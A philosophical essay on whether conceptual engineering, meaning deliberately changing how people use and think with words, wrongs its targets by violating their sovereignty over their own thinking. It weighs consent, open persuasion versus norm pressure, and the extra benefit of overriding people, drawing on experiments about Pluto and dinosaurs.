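# Justifying conceptual engineering against the sovereignty objection: benefit, consent and reasonable endorsement

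## What conceptual engineering does to people and why it needs a defence

Conceptual engineering means deliberately assessing and improving concepts, and getting people to use the improved ones. Scientists and philosophers did this for centuries before it had a name. Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, counts Newton's second law, read as a definition of force, among the early cases. The explicit programme goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 proposed replacing inexact notions with sharper ones that would be more fruitful in scientific theories. More recent projects aim to improve concepts such as truth, belief, race and gender.

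Pinder (2018), in *The Austerity Framework and Semantic Normativity*, gives a simple example. Astronomers had found many rocky and icy bodies with orbits and sizes much like Pluto's, and one of them, Eris, was more massive than Pluto. The everyday concept of a planet didn't settle whether Eris was a tenth planet, so in 2006 the astronomers voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Judging the old concept inadequate, designing a replacement, and getting people to speak and think in line with the new definition were three separate tasks. Philosophers call the third implementation. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, reaches much the same division by taking ordinary definitions of engineering and asking what designing, building and analysing would amount to when the product is a concept.

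A concept can be designed without being implemented, and this matters when asking whether a project wrongs people. If a philosopher designs a concept and argues in a journal that it is better than the current one, readers are free to accept or reject the proposal. Kitsik points out in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* that many of the best-known proposals go no further than this. The ethical trouble starts with implementation, when an engineer (any person or group that deliberately tries to change a concept in use) sets out to alter the concepts of other people, the project's targets.

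Some writers use "conceptual engineering" only for revising existing concepts. Koch, Löhr and Pinder do so in a review of the field, while noting a wider sense that includes introducing new concepts and eliminating old ones. We need the wider sense to ask what engineering does to people, since dropping a slur or coining a word can change how people think as much as any redefinition.

Conceptual engineers usually have respectable motives. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, classifies the reasons for engineering concepts by what has gone wrong. The concept of truth leads to paradoxes. Doctors use the concept of death to decide when they may stop treatment, and families use it to determine when inheritance may begin, but it became too imprecise for these purposes once artificial respiration and organ transplantation arrived. Pejoratives are effective, but they serve a purpose that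 nobody should want served. Sometimes a new purpose needs a new word, as with "website" or "human rights".

### How a concept works on a mind

What an engineer changes depends on what a concept is. On the psychological view, a concept is the body of information in an individual's mind that comes up quickly and automatically when they meet a word. Edouard Machery, whose version both Kitsik and Fischer adopt, locates this information in long-term memory. It may consist of remembered examples, a picture of the typical case, or something like a small theory of how things of that kind behave. Manuel Gustavo Isaac, as Thomasson reports, favours the psychological view because it allows concepts to change over time and lets engineers use psychologists' findings about them. Kitsik lists Steffen Koch among others who approach concepts this way.

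According to Fischer, people who keep seeing red tomatoes come to associate the word "tomato" with redness, and the higher the proportion of red ones, the stronger the association. When they hear the word, the typical features of tomatoes come to mind within about a quarter of a second, and they assume the tomato was red unless something indicates otherwise. Fischer reserves "concept" for what a single word retrieves by itself, and counts other knowledge about the subject as background. For example, "the mechanic checked" brings tyres and brakes to mind, but neither "mechanic" nor "check" does so on its own, so he treats knowledge of what mechanics usually check as background.

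Herman Cappelen, by contrast, holds that engineering aims to change what words apply to, and that what they apply to depends partly on things outside speakers' minds, such as the environment, experts and complex patterns of use. On Pinder's account of this view, the process is therefore mostly inscrutable and out of our control, so the astronomers could not change the meaning of "planet" simply by voting.

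The sovereignty objection is directed at conceptual engineering on the psychological view, according to which the sole aim is to change how people think. A concept affects thought in at least two ways, and engineers have tried to use both.

One way concepts affect people is by prompting inferences. "Boche" is an old slur for Germans, and people who use it infer that someone is cruel from the fact that they are German. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Kitsik quotes, concluded that anyone who rejects that inference has to give up the concept. On the psychological view, another reason to give up the word is that it brings the stereotype to mind and makes it seem plausible. Slurs are the clearest example, but not the only one. Machery wants biologists to stop talking about innateness, because the everyday concept combines being typical of a species, being fixed and having a function. Machery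 argues that biologists believe they are using a technical concept but still draw the everyday inferences without noticing.

People can often decide to ignore a bad inference, but Fischer and Engelhardt found conditions under which they fail. Their participants read sentences such as "Jack sees the problems he left behind", where "sees" means "knows about". A person can know about a problem without facing it, and participants in a preliminary study were confident that spatial inferences of this kind are usually wrong. Yet readers' pupils widened and their reading slowed when the problems lay behind Jack instead of ahead. They also judged the "behind" sentences less plausible, although plain paraphrases about knowing one's past problems had been rated more plausible than those about future problems. Fischer predicts this failure when one sense of a word dominates, people interpret a rarer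 sense by trimming the information attached to the dominant one, and only part of the core of that information fits the rarer sense. These conditions do not hold for every revised word, but where they do, a person can sincerely accept a new definition and still draw inferences from the old meaning.

Concepts also direct attention. Sterken notes in *Linguistic Intervention and Transformative Communicative Disruptions* that for centuries no word picked out the sexual harassment people suffered at work and elsewhere. Sterken also observes that without the term "postpartum depression", new mothers' suffering might go unrecognised. The same is plausible for harassment, because a name makes it easier to notice that several unpleasant episodes are instances of one wrong. Unpolitical projects can also aim to direct attention. Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that philosophers use "belief" only for states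 that show up in how a person acts and feels as well as in what the person endorses intellectually. They would use the less central word "judgment" for intellectual endorsement alone, so that the more prominent word keeps their minds on what Schwitzgebel thinks is the more important phenomenon. The support for this second effect consists mostly of examples like these, while the laboratory findings that Fischer gathers are about inference.

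A single new word can work in both ways. The psychologist George Weinberg introduced "homophobic" in 1969, and the word soon came to describe people with an aversion to homosexuality. Its ending suggests that the aversion is irrational, and its medical sound suggests a condition that needs treatment. Thomasson credits the word with helping to change what people saw as the problem to be fixed, from homosexuality to the aversion to it. People who learned the word in conversation also picked up its suggestions, whether or not anyone had argued for them.

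### How engineers get a concept into use

The obvious way to change people's concepts is by argument. The engineer tells people what is wrong with the concept they have, offers another, and explains how it would change their thinking. Thomasson puts public argument first among the ways to change a community's use of a word, following Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who study how social norms change. They say the argument has to start from something the listeners already believe or value. They add that it is sometimes better to leave the argument implicit, so that people discover the inconsistency for themselves and do not feel manipulated. People who follow an explicit argument know what they are being offered and can turn it down. But an engineer who wants to change how a whole culture thinks will struggle even to reach everyone, let alone convince them.

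In a 2021 passage that Kitsik quotes, Mark Pinder suggests recruiting speakers whom others follow. The engineer publicises her new definition and tries to convince "a high-profile group of users to defer to her definition", then moves on to influential people in other communities. Pinder wants her to offer compelling arguments and powerful examples, but the arguments may reach only the influential. Others may change how they talk just by following someone they admire, without ever hearing the case for the change.

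Thomasson and Christian Nimtz use social norms to explain how engineers can change the way people use words. A social norm, in the sense Thomasson takes from Bicchieri and Mercier, is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think that they should too, perhaps with a penalty if they do not. Rules for using words fit this description well enough. Thomasson lists public correction and shaming, rejected articles, loss of credibility and ostracism among the penalties for breaking them. To change the rule, an engineer changes the expectations, using argument, official edicts or trendsetters. Nimtz thinks that convincing a few people can be enough if they are the ones "whom ordinary speakers look to in the matter". *Implementing Conceptual Engineering* proposes learning from the communication strategies of social movements, which face a similar task. When a norm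 becomes established, some people comply because they find the reasons good and others because they trust those who do. Others comply to avoid embarrassment and may remain unconvinced.

Norms can be changed only within limits. Cappelen points out that the US Supreme Court's definition of corporations as persons never changed what "person" means, and takes this as evidence that we lack control over meaning. Thomasson replies that the change was too far from ordinary usage to catch on, so the definition only added a technical legal sense. Authorities can more easily change how terms are used inside their own institutions. Queloz and Bieber, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, examine the political dangers of extending such control.

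Sterken describes a stranger method: talking as if the word already had its new meaning, or interpreting other people as if they had used it that way. Sterken is especially interested in cases where the hearer is not fully aware of what is going on. In one example, Ben, who has just learned that his daughter is autistic, remarks that children with autism grow up to be adults with autism. He doesn't know that some people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism" because they regard autism as central to who someone is. Sarah answers as though he had called autism an accidental feature of people, and says she would have expected him to know better. Ben's confusion is meant to make him think about the phrase, and perhaps see the point of changing it. Sterken admits that the method is risky, that it can amount to misleading people, and that some hearers will never work out what the speaker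 meant. Sterken thinks it is defensible only if the reformer has good reason to expect a fair chance of success and no serious damage to the language. Even then, the hearer starts out unaware and becomes convinced only if he actually reflects.

All of these methods except argument can change a person's concepts without that person's agreement. Argument can do so only indirectly, once enough convinced speakers have changed the usage that everyone else absorbs. An intervention is usually called non-consultative if the engineer does not ask the targets about it, or asks them and ignores the answer.

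### The complaint and what an answer to it has to do

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later compared personal sovereignty to sovereignty over territory. I am sovereign over my body if I alone decide what happens there, so long as I am capable of deciding, and if some things may not be done to it without my consent. Kitsik, who quotes both, applies the idea to how people form beliefs. On this view, people have a right to govern their own thinking, and an outsider who takes over part of it intrudes as a trespasser does, even if the outsider is right. Feinberg accepted that other people will sometimes know better than I do what is good for me, but he still denied them the right to step in, because "autonomy is even more important a thing than personal well-being".

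That makes well-meaning interference the interesting case, and philosophers have a name for the kind that concerns belief. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's influential definition of epistemic paternalism sets three conditions:

1. Someone interferes with a person's ability to find, collect and evaluate information in whatever way that person sees fit.
2. They do so without consulting the person.
3. They aim to improve the person's epistemic situation, possibly as a means to some further end.

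A judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury meets all three conditions. The jurors cannot weigh evidence they might have wanted, and nobody has asked them. The judge does this to help them reach a true verdict, since people tend to give such evidence too much weight. An engineer who tries to get people to stop using a slur, so that they will stop drawing a false inference, can meet the conditions too. Projects that redirect attention meet them only if "epistemic" covers more than getting at the truth, and Kitsik extends the word to include attending to what is important.

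The definition is so wide that it arguably covers telling a stranger the time rounded to the nearest minute, which no sensible stranger would object to. Kitsik therefore argues that in a narrower class of cases, including some conceptual engineering, the targets could reasonably regard the interference as violating their sovereignty.

Even there, the violation gives only a pro tanto reason against the project, meaning a reason that has real weight but that other reasons can outweigh. Suppose you promised to meet a friend for lunch but stopped on the way to help at a road accident. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation, because your promise was still a reason to be on time, even though the accident gave you a stronger reason to stop. If you had misread your diary and the lunch was actually the next day, you would have had no such reason to outweigh and would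 owe no explanation.

A defender of conceptual engineering can likewise deny that the targets have any complaint. Alternatively, the defender can try to justify the project despite the complaint, by granting that the targets could reasonably feel intruded upon and showing that the reasons for going ahead are stronger. Kitsik allows that jurors might reasonably regard the withholding of evidence as a violation of their sovereignty, yet be unreasonable in concluding that the judge ought not to have withheld it. What would have to be true of a conceptual engineering project for its targets to be in the same position?

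## Deciding whether a project faces the sovereignty objection

A project's targets can be in the jurors' position only if they have a reasonable complaint to begin with, and plenty of attempts to change how people think give them none. Kitsik calls the kind that does "paternalistic cognitive engineering" and sets three conditions for it:

1. Someone deliberately shapes another person's belief-formation, relying on assumptions about how that person's mind works, in a way the person could reasonably regard as violating their sovereignty.
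2. They do not consult the person.
3. They aim to improve the person's thinking, for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Ahlstrom-Vij's definition already included the conditions about consultation and improvement, but it covered interference of any kind, whereas Kitsik counts only shaping that is deliberate and open to reasonable objection. This narrower category excludes some paternalism that people resent. For example, a doctor who tells a patient a diagnosis the patient had asked not to hear has overridden a clear wish, but hasn't made use of anything about how the patient's mind works.

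### The argument

Kitsik's first premise is that competent adults are sovereign over their own belief-formation. The second is that if I exercise significant control over your beliefs by working on your mind, when I could in principle have openly persuaded, informed or educated you, you could reasonably regard what I did as a violation. Kitsik then argues that some conceptual engineers do this to people for their own good, without consulting them. It follows that there is a pro tanto reason against these engineers' projects.

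Kitsik illustrates the premise about control with a medical case. A doctor thinks a patient should have an operation, and knows that people choose surgery more often when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, a framing effect that Grundmann notes in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*. So the doctor truthfully says that the chance of survival is 99%, without mentioning the 1% chance of dying. The doctor could instead have recommended the operation outright, given the figures and explained the reasoning, which would have left the patient with more control over the decision. A patient who later learned why the doctor chose those words could reasonably think that the doctor had gone too far. The case is about a choice rather than a belief, but Kitsik suggests that we might treat a good choice as a true belief about what to do.

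The idea behind the premise comes partly from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's 2010 criticism of nudges. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them, by making a small change to the setting, such as putting healthy food at eye level. Hausman and Welch object to nudges that exploit flaws in decision-making, which they call shaping, because such nudges reduce people's control over their own deliberation. Kitsik does not require a flaw. This matters for concepts because a word calls up a false stereotype through ordinary memory, which works the same way when the associations are accurate.

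Kitsik thinks that conceptual engineers whose projects target inferences could usually argue instead. For example, they could explain why the stereotype behind the word "Boche" is false rather than try to get rid of the word. If a project redirects attention, the engineer must have some case for thinking that the neglected thing is important, or the project would be unjustified. Kitsik argues that the engineer could put this case to the targets. The engineer could even invite them to try out the new concept and see what they notice, since they would still be free to stop using it.

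### What the targets could reasonably think

Kitsik stops short of saying that these projects violate anyone's sovereignty. People differ widely in what they regard as an intrusion. Some are disturbed that a cafeteria has arranged the food to influence them, while others do not mind or are even grateful. Kitsik does not think either group is unreasonable. If both attitudes are reasonable, it is hard to see what would make the arrangement objectively a violation or objectively harmless.

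On Kitsik's account, the test is whether someone who learned of the project, either while it was being planned or afterwards, could reasonably feel violated. The targets' actual feelings don't settle this. People can feel intruded upon when someone politely challenges their political convictions with good arguments, but that is no reason to stop making them. So an outcry does not prove that the complaint is a good one, and an engineer cannot dismiss the complaint with a survey showing that most people don't care, or by pointing out that nobody noticed.

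Kitsik admits to assuming, without much argument, that it is reasonable to be this protective of one's own thinking, and much depends on that assumption. It is modest in one respect, since some people can be happy to be steered without this showing that others are wrong to object. To reject it, a critic would have to show that it is unreasonable to prefer open persuasion to being steered, even when open persuasion is possible.

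### Everyday talk

Fabien Medvecky comes closest to making that criticism. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, summarise Medvecky's view that interfering with one another's beliefs is mundane and necessary. Whenever we tell people things, we select what they need and leave out the rest, usually without asking them. Medvecky concludes that the suspicion of epistemic paternalism rests on the mistaken assumption that people can and want to know things without interference from others.

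Kitsik can accept nearly all of this. Someone who rounds off the time without thinking isn't deliberately shaping anyone's beliefs, and the hearer would have no reasonable complaint even if the rounding were deliberate. People can also prefer open persuasion without wanting to find everything out alone, as the patient does who relies on the doctor for an honest recommendation.

Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, raises a similar problem about books. Suppose you write a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and some of the students change their views. You have affected their inquiry and left them better off, but without their consent. Jackson doesn't think this is clearly paternalistic, and suggests that only intentional and significant interference should count. Interference comes in degrees, from a neighbour who tells you about their day, to a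 teacher who presents only the arguments for one view, to threats and brainwashing. Jackson concedes that "significant" is still not precise enough.

Kitsik's "significant control" is imprecise in the same way, so we have to judge where changing a concept belongs on Jackson's scale. Telling someone a fact usually gives them one belief, which they can examine, whereas changing a word's associations can affect what they assume every time the word comes up. This is a good reason to count a successful change to a common word as significant. Introducing a technical term that a few specialists use once a month probably isn't significant.

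### Giving reasons and leaving control

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, rejects the common criticism that nudging bypasses people's reason. Levy thinks that when a doctor mentions an operation's survival rate, the patient hears an implicit recommendation, and a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have the operation. In a study of lung specialists, researchers described a patient's symptoms and asked whether to order a scan, and 54% of the doctors ordered one. A second group heard that someone had already ordered the scan but that it had not yet taken place, and only 29% of them cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, because they thought only the symptoms should have mattered. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, so it was not irrational to give it weight.

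Grundmann thinks that this explanation fits only some nudges. People often stay with a default option because changing it is too much trouble, whether or not they take the default as advice. In a 2021 reply to critics, Grundmann adds that describing an outcome as a loss affects people even when they are considering a hypothetical case and nobody is recommending anything. Grundmann also cites an experiment in which Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line in length. When confederates gave an obviously false answer, the subjects agreed with them 37% of the time. Grundmann argues that if the subjects had been treating those answers as evidence, what they could see for themselves should have defeated it. Still, Grundmann grants that Levy can explain many nudging effects as responses to reasons, and calls the opposite verdict tentative until psychologists know more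 about the mechanisms.

Kitsik's argument does not depend on who wins this dispute. Even if the doctor's wording gave the patient a reason, the doctor chose it to bring about a particular decision, when an open recommendation would have left the patient with more control. Parmer (2023) supports this reply with a different argument in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. Parmer argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this is itself a worry, because the designer of a nudge can rely on their good reasoning to lead them to the choice the designer wants.

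We often believe people because they are charming or sound sure of themselves, so open persuasion may not seem very different from calculated influence. Hausman and Welch concede this in a passage quoted in the blog post *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, but they say that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains". On their view, someone who calculates how to shape another person's choice is imposing their will, even if chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly.

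Kitsik is right that giving someone a reason does not settle whether you have taken too much control. But the dispute between Levy and Grundmann bears on how much control the doctor took. If the patient hears the 99% figure as advice, as Levy supposes, the patient can ask what lies behind it or decide to discount it, and the doctor has taken rather little control. If the figure influences the patient without the patient noticing, the patient cannot question it. Changes to concepts are often more like this second case. People whose associations had been deliberately altered might be as unaware of the effect as Machery's biologists are. If so, they could have a stronger complaint than the patient.

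### When open persuasion is available

For Kitsik, open persuasion can count as available even when it is harder, slower, more expensive and slightly less effective than the alternative. In the jury case, the court could tell the jurors about their bias and teach them how to counteract it, instead of withholding the evidence. That would take much longer, and the jurors might still judge less reliably than if they had never heard the evidence, but Kitsik considers this option available enough to make their complaint reasonable. Evan Riley, whom Kitsik cites, gives a larger-scale example. A government worried about low turnout could nudge people to vote, or it could set aside three days before the election for public discussion and debate.

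This condition may seem too easy to meet to be useful. An engineer with enough resources can nearly always explain things to people, so hardly any project will lack such an alternative. In practice, then, the amount of control mostly determines which projects face the objection.

A stricter test for when open persuasion is available would have a worse result. If persuasion counted as unavailable whenever it was very burdensome, engineers could remove their targets' complaint just by showing that talking to them would be a great burden. It makes more sense to admit the complaint and weigh the burden against it, which is possible because the complaint is only a pro tanto reason. We therefore learn fairly little from finding that a project faces the objection, since many projects will, including some that are easy to justify.

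Sometimes argument cannot produce the effect the engineer wants, because people can keep making old inferences after sincerely changing their minds. Kitsik accepts that teaching people would not have exactly the same effects as changing their concepts, but thinks it is enough that both serve the same general aim. Someone who has learned that a stereotype is false may still think of it when they hear a slur, but can at least distrust the thought.

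There may also be cases with no open alternative, perhaps because there is no time. Kitsik treats an available alternative as enough to make the complaint reasonable, but doesn't say the complaint is unreasonable without one. Kitsik writes that it is reasonable to wish that others would not exercise significant control over our thinking, and "especially" so when they could have persuaded us. So the lack of an alternative weakens the complaint but doesn't necessarily remove it.

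### Engineers who serve themselves

The sovereignty objection differs from the complaint that engineers are serving their own interests and from the worry that they may be wrong about what is good for people. That worry leads Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, to argue that justified paternalists must be unusually well placed to know what is good for others.

In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields (2021) argues that philosophers too readily assume that people who argue about a concept want to find the best or correct one. Shields's main example is a US Justice Department memo of August 2002. Under the memo's definition, physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or even death, which left room for waterboarding. David Luban told Congress that the memos on interrogation read as if their writers had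 worked backwards from the conclusion they wanted. An appeal to precedent should have led them to *United States v. Lee*, in which the court upheld the convictions of law enforcement officials who had waterboarded prisoners, but the memo did not cite it.

If Luban is right, the memo writers practiced what Shields calls conceptual domination. Conceptual dominators use institutions and their authority to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests of theirs unrelated to getting the concept right. Those interests are typically material, though in the case of the memos they were political.

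We can't tell from the definition alone whether someone is a dominator. Shields imagines a scholar and a lobbyist who both hold that spending money is a form of speech, a view that benefits corporations. The scholar has thought about it and is sincere, even if mistaken. The lobbyist is drafting legislation to further corporate interests and would want the same definition regardless of the arguments. To tell them apart, we usually have to watch what they do over time, including how they respond to criticism. Holding a consultation is, by itself, weak evidence that someone is not a dominator. Shields describes a manager who schedules regular meetings, seems to listen carefully to the employees, and then ignores what they said.

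The lobbyist is not a paternalist, because they aren't trying to improve other people's thinking. But the people whose concept the lobbyist changes may still have a complaint about their sovereignty, since a trespasser who comes to steal intrudes at least as much as one who comes to tidy up. Kitsik sets selfish engineers aside because their ethical problems are more obvious than those of benevolent ones. Shields allows that domination is not always unjust, all things considered. For example, legislators in a public health emergency might have to settle on a definition before the experts have finished debating it.

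### Questions to ask of a project

Someone who has to judge a particular project can ask the following questions in order:

1. Does the engineer set out to change how other people think, relying on assumptions about how their minds work?
2. Are there people whose thinking would change without the engineer having consulted them?
3. Is the change meant to improve those people's thinking, at least as a means to something else?
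4. Would it give the engineer significant control over what they infer or notice?
5. Could the engineer openly persuade, inform or educate them instead, even at greater cost?

If the answer to every question is yes, the project faces the objection. Projects most clearly escape it when they were never meant to influence other people's minds, when everyone affected was free to refuse, or when their effects are trivial. If the only "no" is to the question about improvement, the project may be domination, which is no better.

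The astronomers' vote on "planet" probably avoids the sovereignty objection at the first question, because they wanted to settle what to call Eris and Pluto, and their reasons did not depend on how the public's minds work. Schwitzgebel's proposal about "belief" does depend on how minds work, since the prominent word is supposed to direct philosophers' attention, but it avoids the objection because he consults those philosophers. On Kitsik's account, a consultative engineer offers people the change, explains its aims and how it is supposed to work, and leaves them free to reject it. Schwitzgebel does this in print.

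Suppose the editors of the leading biology journals, convinced by Machery, quietly delete the word "innate" from every paper they accept and never say why. They do this to improve the biologists' own thinking. They have consulted nobody, their influence extends across the whole field, and they could have argued their case in an editorial instead. This project therefore faces the objection. It would avoid the objection if they published the editorial and let authors who disagreed keep the word.

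A project can consult some of its targets and not others. If an engineer follows Nimtz's advice and convinces only the speakers whom others look to, only those speakers have had the chance to refuse. Kitsik counts the project as non-consultative for everyone who then picks up the new usage without hearing the argument. It also helps to ask whether the method would still work if the engineer told the targets exactly what was going on. If it wouldn't, the engineer has almost certainly not consulted them. The doctor, for example, could hardly say, "I'm giving you the survival rate because it will make you more likely to agree", and expect the wording to work as well.

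## Benefit to the people whose concepts are changed

A conceptual engineer accused of overriding people might answer that the project is good for them. The biology editors who delete "innate" could say that their authors will draw fewer bad inferences. That can't be a full answer, because every paternalist, wise or foolish, aims to improve other people's thinking. A stronger version of the argument is based on what would happen to people's concepts without the engineering.

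### What happens to concepts that nobody engineers

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular in 2008, defend it by pointing out that something will influence people's choices whatever we do. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and customers will tend to choose it. If the manager doesn't consider their health, chance or someone with other interests will determine which food goes there. Kitsik extends this argument to concepts, which guide what people infer and notice whether or not an engineer intervenes. If people are left to govern their own concepts, those concepts may in effect be shaped by accident and by other people's designs.

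In some ways the argument works better for concepts than for food. According to Fischer, readers automatically assume that a secretary is a woman because of what they have seen and read. Nobody chose this association, so an engineer who weakens it seems to take away little control that anyone was exercising. And some people who shape concepts are worse than careless, as the Justice Department's definition of torture suggests. An engineer who holds back out of respect for people's sovereignty may just let people like these shape concepts instead.

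Still, a person who neglects a garden owns it and can object when a neighbour comes in to weed. Similarly, the argument gives the engineer a reason to act, but the people whose concepts are changed can still complain. The point about ill-disposed people also counts against making such changes easy to impose, because any method that lets a benevolent engineer change a word without winning the argument will work just as well for anyone else who gains control of it. Queloz and Bieber think that trying to make conceptual engineering easy to implement conflicts with liberal democratic politics, although they see good reasons for institutional control in some settings, such as professions that depend on coordinated changes to their concepts.

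### Explaining as an alternative

Kitsik replies that, instead of changing people's concepts without asking or doing nothing, the engineer can teach people how concepts influence their thinking, suggest changes, and give reasons for them. People who know this can take charge of their own concepts. Kitsik therefore doubts that concern for people's own thinking outweighs their complaint, but doesn't rule it out.

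Under this reply, the engineer has to show that people would be a good deal better off if the new concept were imposed on them than if the engineer explained the proposal and let them decide. Showing that the new concept is better for them than the old one is no longer enough. If explaining would achieve most of the benefit, only the remainder counts in favour of overriding anyone.

Some people are in the cafeteria manager's position. A lexicographer has to write some definition of "marriage", and choosing a helpful wording over a careless one needs little defence. Even so, the lexicographer can explain the choice in a preface. An activist who pressures speakers doesn't have the lexicographer's excuse, because the activist doesn't have to pressure anyone.

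### Old inferences after a change of mind

Fischer and Machery give defenders of conceptual engineering their best grounds for doubting that explanation is enough. Their work on "sees" and "innate" suggests that people can sincerely accept a new definition and still draw the old inferences. Fischer adds that warning readers about a word's special sense doesn't help in the troublesome cases. Such a warning can strengthen a rival set of associations, but in these cases readers have to suppress part of a single set.

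Even the person who introduces a new sense of a word can keep making inferences that depend on the old one. In 1956 the philosopher A. J. Ayer used "see" in a sense in which Macbeth sees a dagger if his experience is like seeing one, even if no dagger is there. Ayer then argued that, since there was no real dagger, Macbeth must have seen something else, a private object called a sense-datum. The argument works only if seeing requires something to be there, and the new sense was supposed to drop that requirement. Fischer takes this as a sign that Ayer could not help making the old inference. A single bad argument could have other causes, but ignorance of the new sense wasn't one of them, since Ayer explained it at some length.

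Whole theories can linger in the same way. In an experiment that Fischer describes, Arvid Guterstam and colleagues asked people how far an object could tilt before it fell over. When a picture showed someone looking at the object, the answers shifted as if the person's gaze were pushing it with a force of about a hundredth of a newton. Yet 95% of the participants rejected the idea that eyes send out beams.

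*Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter, 2025) summarises Machery's further claim that people are naturally drawn to features of some concepts, including innateness, and that this makes those concepts hard to revise.

These findings can be used to argue for engineering people's concepts without asking them. Fischer notes that associations change only slowly, as what people see and hear changes. A biologist who has decided to give up "innate" but hears colleagues use it every day will probably keep the old associations. Kitsik grants that engineers might therefore have to convert a large population to change how even a small, willing group thinks.

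But the biologist who wants to be rid of the concept welcomes a change in how colleagues talk. The colleagues are the ones with a complaint, and they don't benefit just because the biologist does.

Changing how everyone talks may not remove the old associations either, though it may make them less harmful. Partly because of political activism, the ending "-phobic" now appears more often in words for social attitudes, such as "homophobic", than in words for medical conditions. Fischer reports early evidence that readers of "homophobic" still automatically infer a mental health condition, although the inference doesn't affect their further judgments.

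An engineer who relies on explanation can also choose proposals that people can follow. Fischer recommends giving the new sense to a word whose usual associations all still apply, so that people only have to add to them. If some of those associations no longer apply, it is better to avoid words with one dominant sense. Researchers have so far found the problem in words where a single sense accounted for at least two thirds of uses.

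### Explaining planets and dinosaurs

Landes and Reuter tested how much a short, open explanation can change people's concepts. They tried to align them with those of scientists, for whom Pluto is not a planet and birds are dinosaurs, so that dinosaurs never entirely died out. They thought it would be unethical to use their authority to spread concepts that weren't in the participants' interests as thinkers. Most of the relevant experts agreed on the concepts in these cases, and the researchers could present the reasons as openly as a popular science magazine would.

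Landes and Reuter recruited 1,091 people in Britain and the United States through an online survey platform. Of these, 730 read about one of the two concepts, either in a text of about 200 words or in a longer version with pictures. They were then invited to a second survey, which was disguised as unrelated so that they wouldn't give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It used a different account, a different look, and filler questions. The typical gap between the surveys was about five hours, and the longest was about three days. After some participants dropped out and 12 were excluded for guessing the purpose, 548 remained for comparison with a control group of 361 people who had read nothing.

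Each person did one of three tasks:

- say which of four things were planets, or which were dinosaurs
- complete the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..."
- list three characteristics that came to mind when they thought of Pluto or of dinosaurs

The explanations clearly changed how people sorted things for both concepts. The open-ended tasks, which are a better guide to what a word brings to mind unprompted, gave different results for the two. People who had read about Pluto were around 20 percentage points less likely to describe it as a planet, but those who had read about dinosaurs were not significantly less likely to describe them as extinct. Landes and Reuter acknowledge that participants who counted a seagull as a dinosaur may have learned a fact without changing what "dinosaur" made them think of.

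The Pluto revision may have been easier because more people had already heard about it. In a follow-up study with 180 people, 49% of those asked about Pluto agreed that it is technically not a planet, while only 16% of those asked about eagles agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Landes and Reuter suggest that a revision may need to be introduced gradually, since a single explanation might not be enough.

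The experiment gives Kitsik's reply some support. A few minutes of open explanation changed how people classified things, and in one case it seems to have also changed what came to mind. Nobody knows whether the effect would last for years, and the dinosaur result shows that explanation can fail to change the associations an engineer cares about. But the study didn't compare explanation with social pressure, so it gives no reason to think that pressure would have worked better. Even with official authority behind the change, Landes and Reuter estimated that, sixteen years after the astronomers' vote, 60% to 80% of the platform's British and American users still thought of Pluto as a planet by default.

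### Counting only the extra benefit

Suppose an engineer wants to change how 1,000 speakers understand a word, purely for their own good. Open persuasion would change the concepts of 250 of them. Norm pressure, meaning public correction, disapproval and the example of admired speakers, would change those of 600. The engineer has an 80% chance of being right about the new concept, and a mistake would harm each person as much as a success would help.

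If we count a successful change in one person as one unit of benefit, each change has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Persuasion is then worth 250 × 0.6 = 150 units and pressure 600 × 0.6 = 360. Since persuasion was available, only the difference of 210 units counts as a reason to override people. An engineer who counted all 360 would be comparing pressure with doing nothing.

| Probability that the engineer is right | Persuasion | Norm pressure | Extra benefit of pressure |
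|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 250 | 600 | 350 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 360 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −50 | −120 | −70 |

At a confidence of 0.5, neither method has any expected benefit, and below that the more effective method does more expected harm. The engineer needs to be more confident if mistakes do more harm than successes do good. If a mistake did four times as much harm as a success did good, the expected benefit would be zero even at 0.8.

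The example also favors pressure by assuming that persuasion works equally well for good and bad proposals. People who hear the reasons for a bad proposal might notice that they are poor. Suppose only 100 people accepted the proposal if the engineer was wrong, instead of 250. Persuasion would then be worth 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 100 = 180 units, and the extra benefit of pressure would fall from 210 to 180. If people comply with pressure just to avoid embarrassment, they will do so whether or not the proposal is good. Some of them may also change only what they say, in which case the engineer shouldn't count them among the 600.

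### Well-being and the weight of sovereignty

The 210 units still have to be weighed against the complaint, and how to weigh them depends on what makes conceptual engineering worthwhile. The moral philosopher Roger Crisp thinks the reasons for it rest mostly on well-being, both the engineer's own and other people's. On this view, the fact that a new concept would track the truth better is a reason to promote it only if knowledge or understanding is part of a good life, or leads to something else that is.

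Crisp supports this by comparing understanding with beauty. G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody saw it. Crisp expects that many people who agree with Moore would still refuse to create such a world if it also had to contain one person whose life was nothing but a nagging headache. If understanding is like beauty in this respect, whatever value it has apart from what it adds to anyone's life is too small to justify much engineering.

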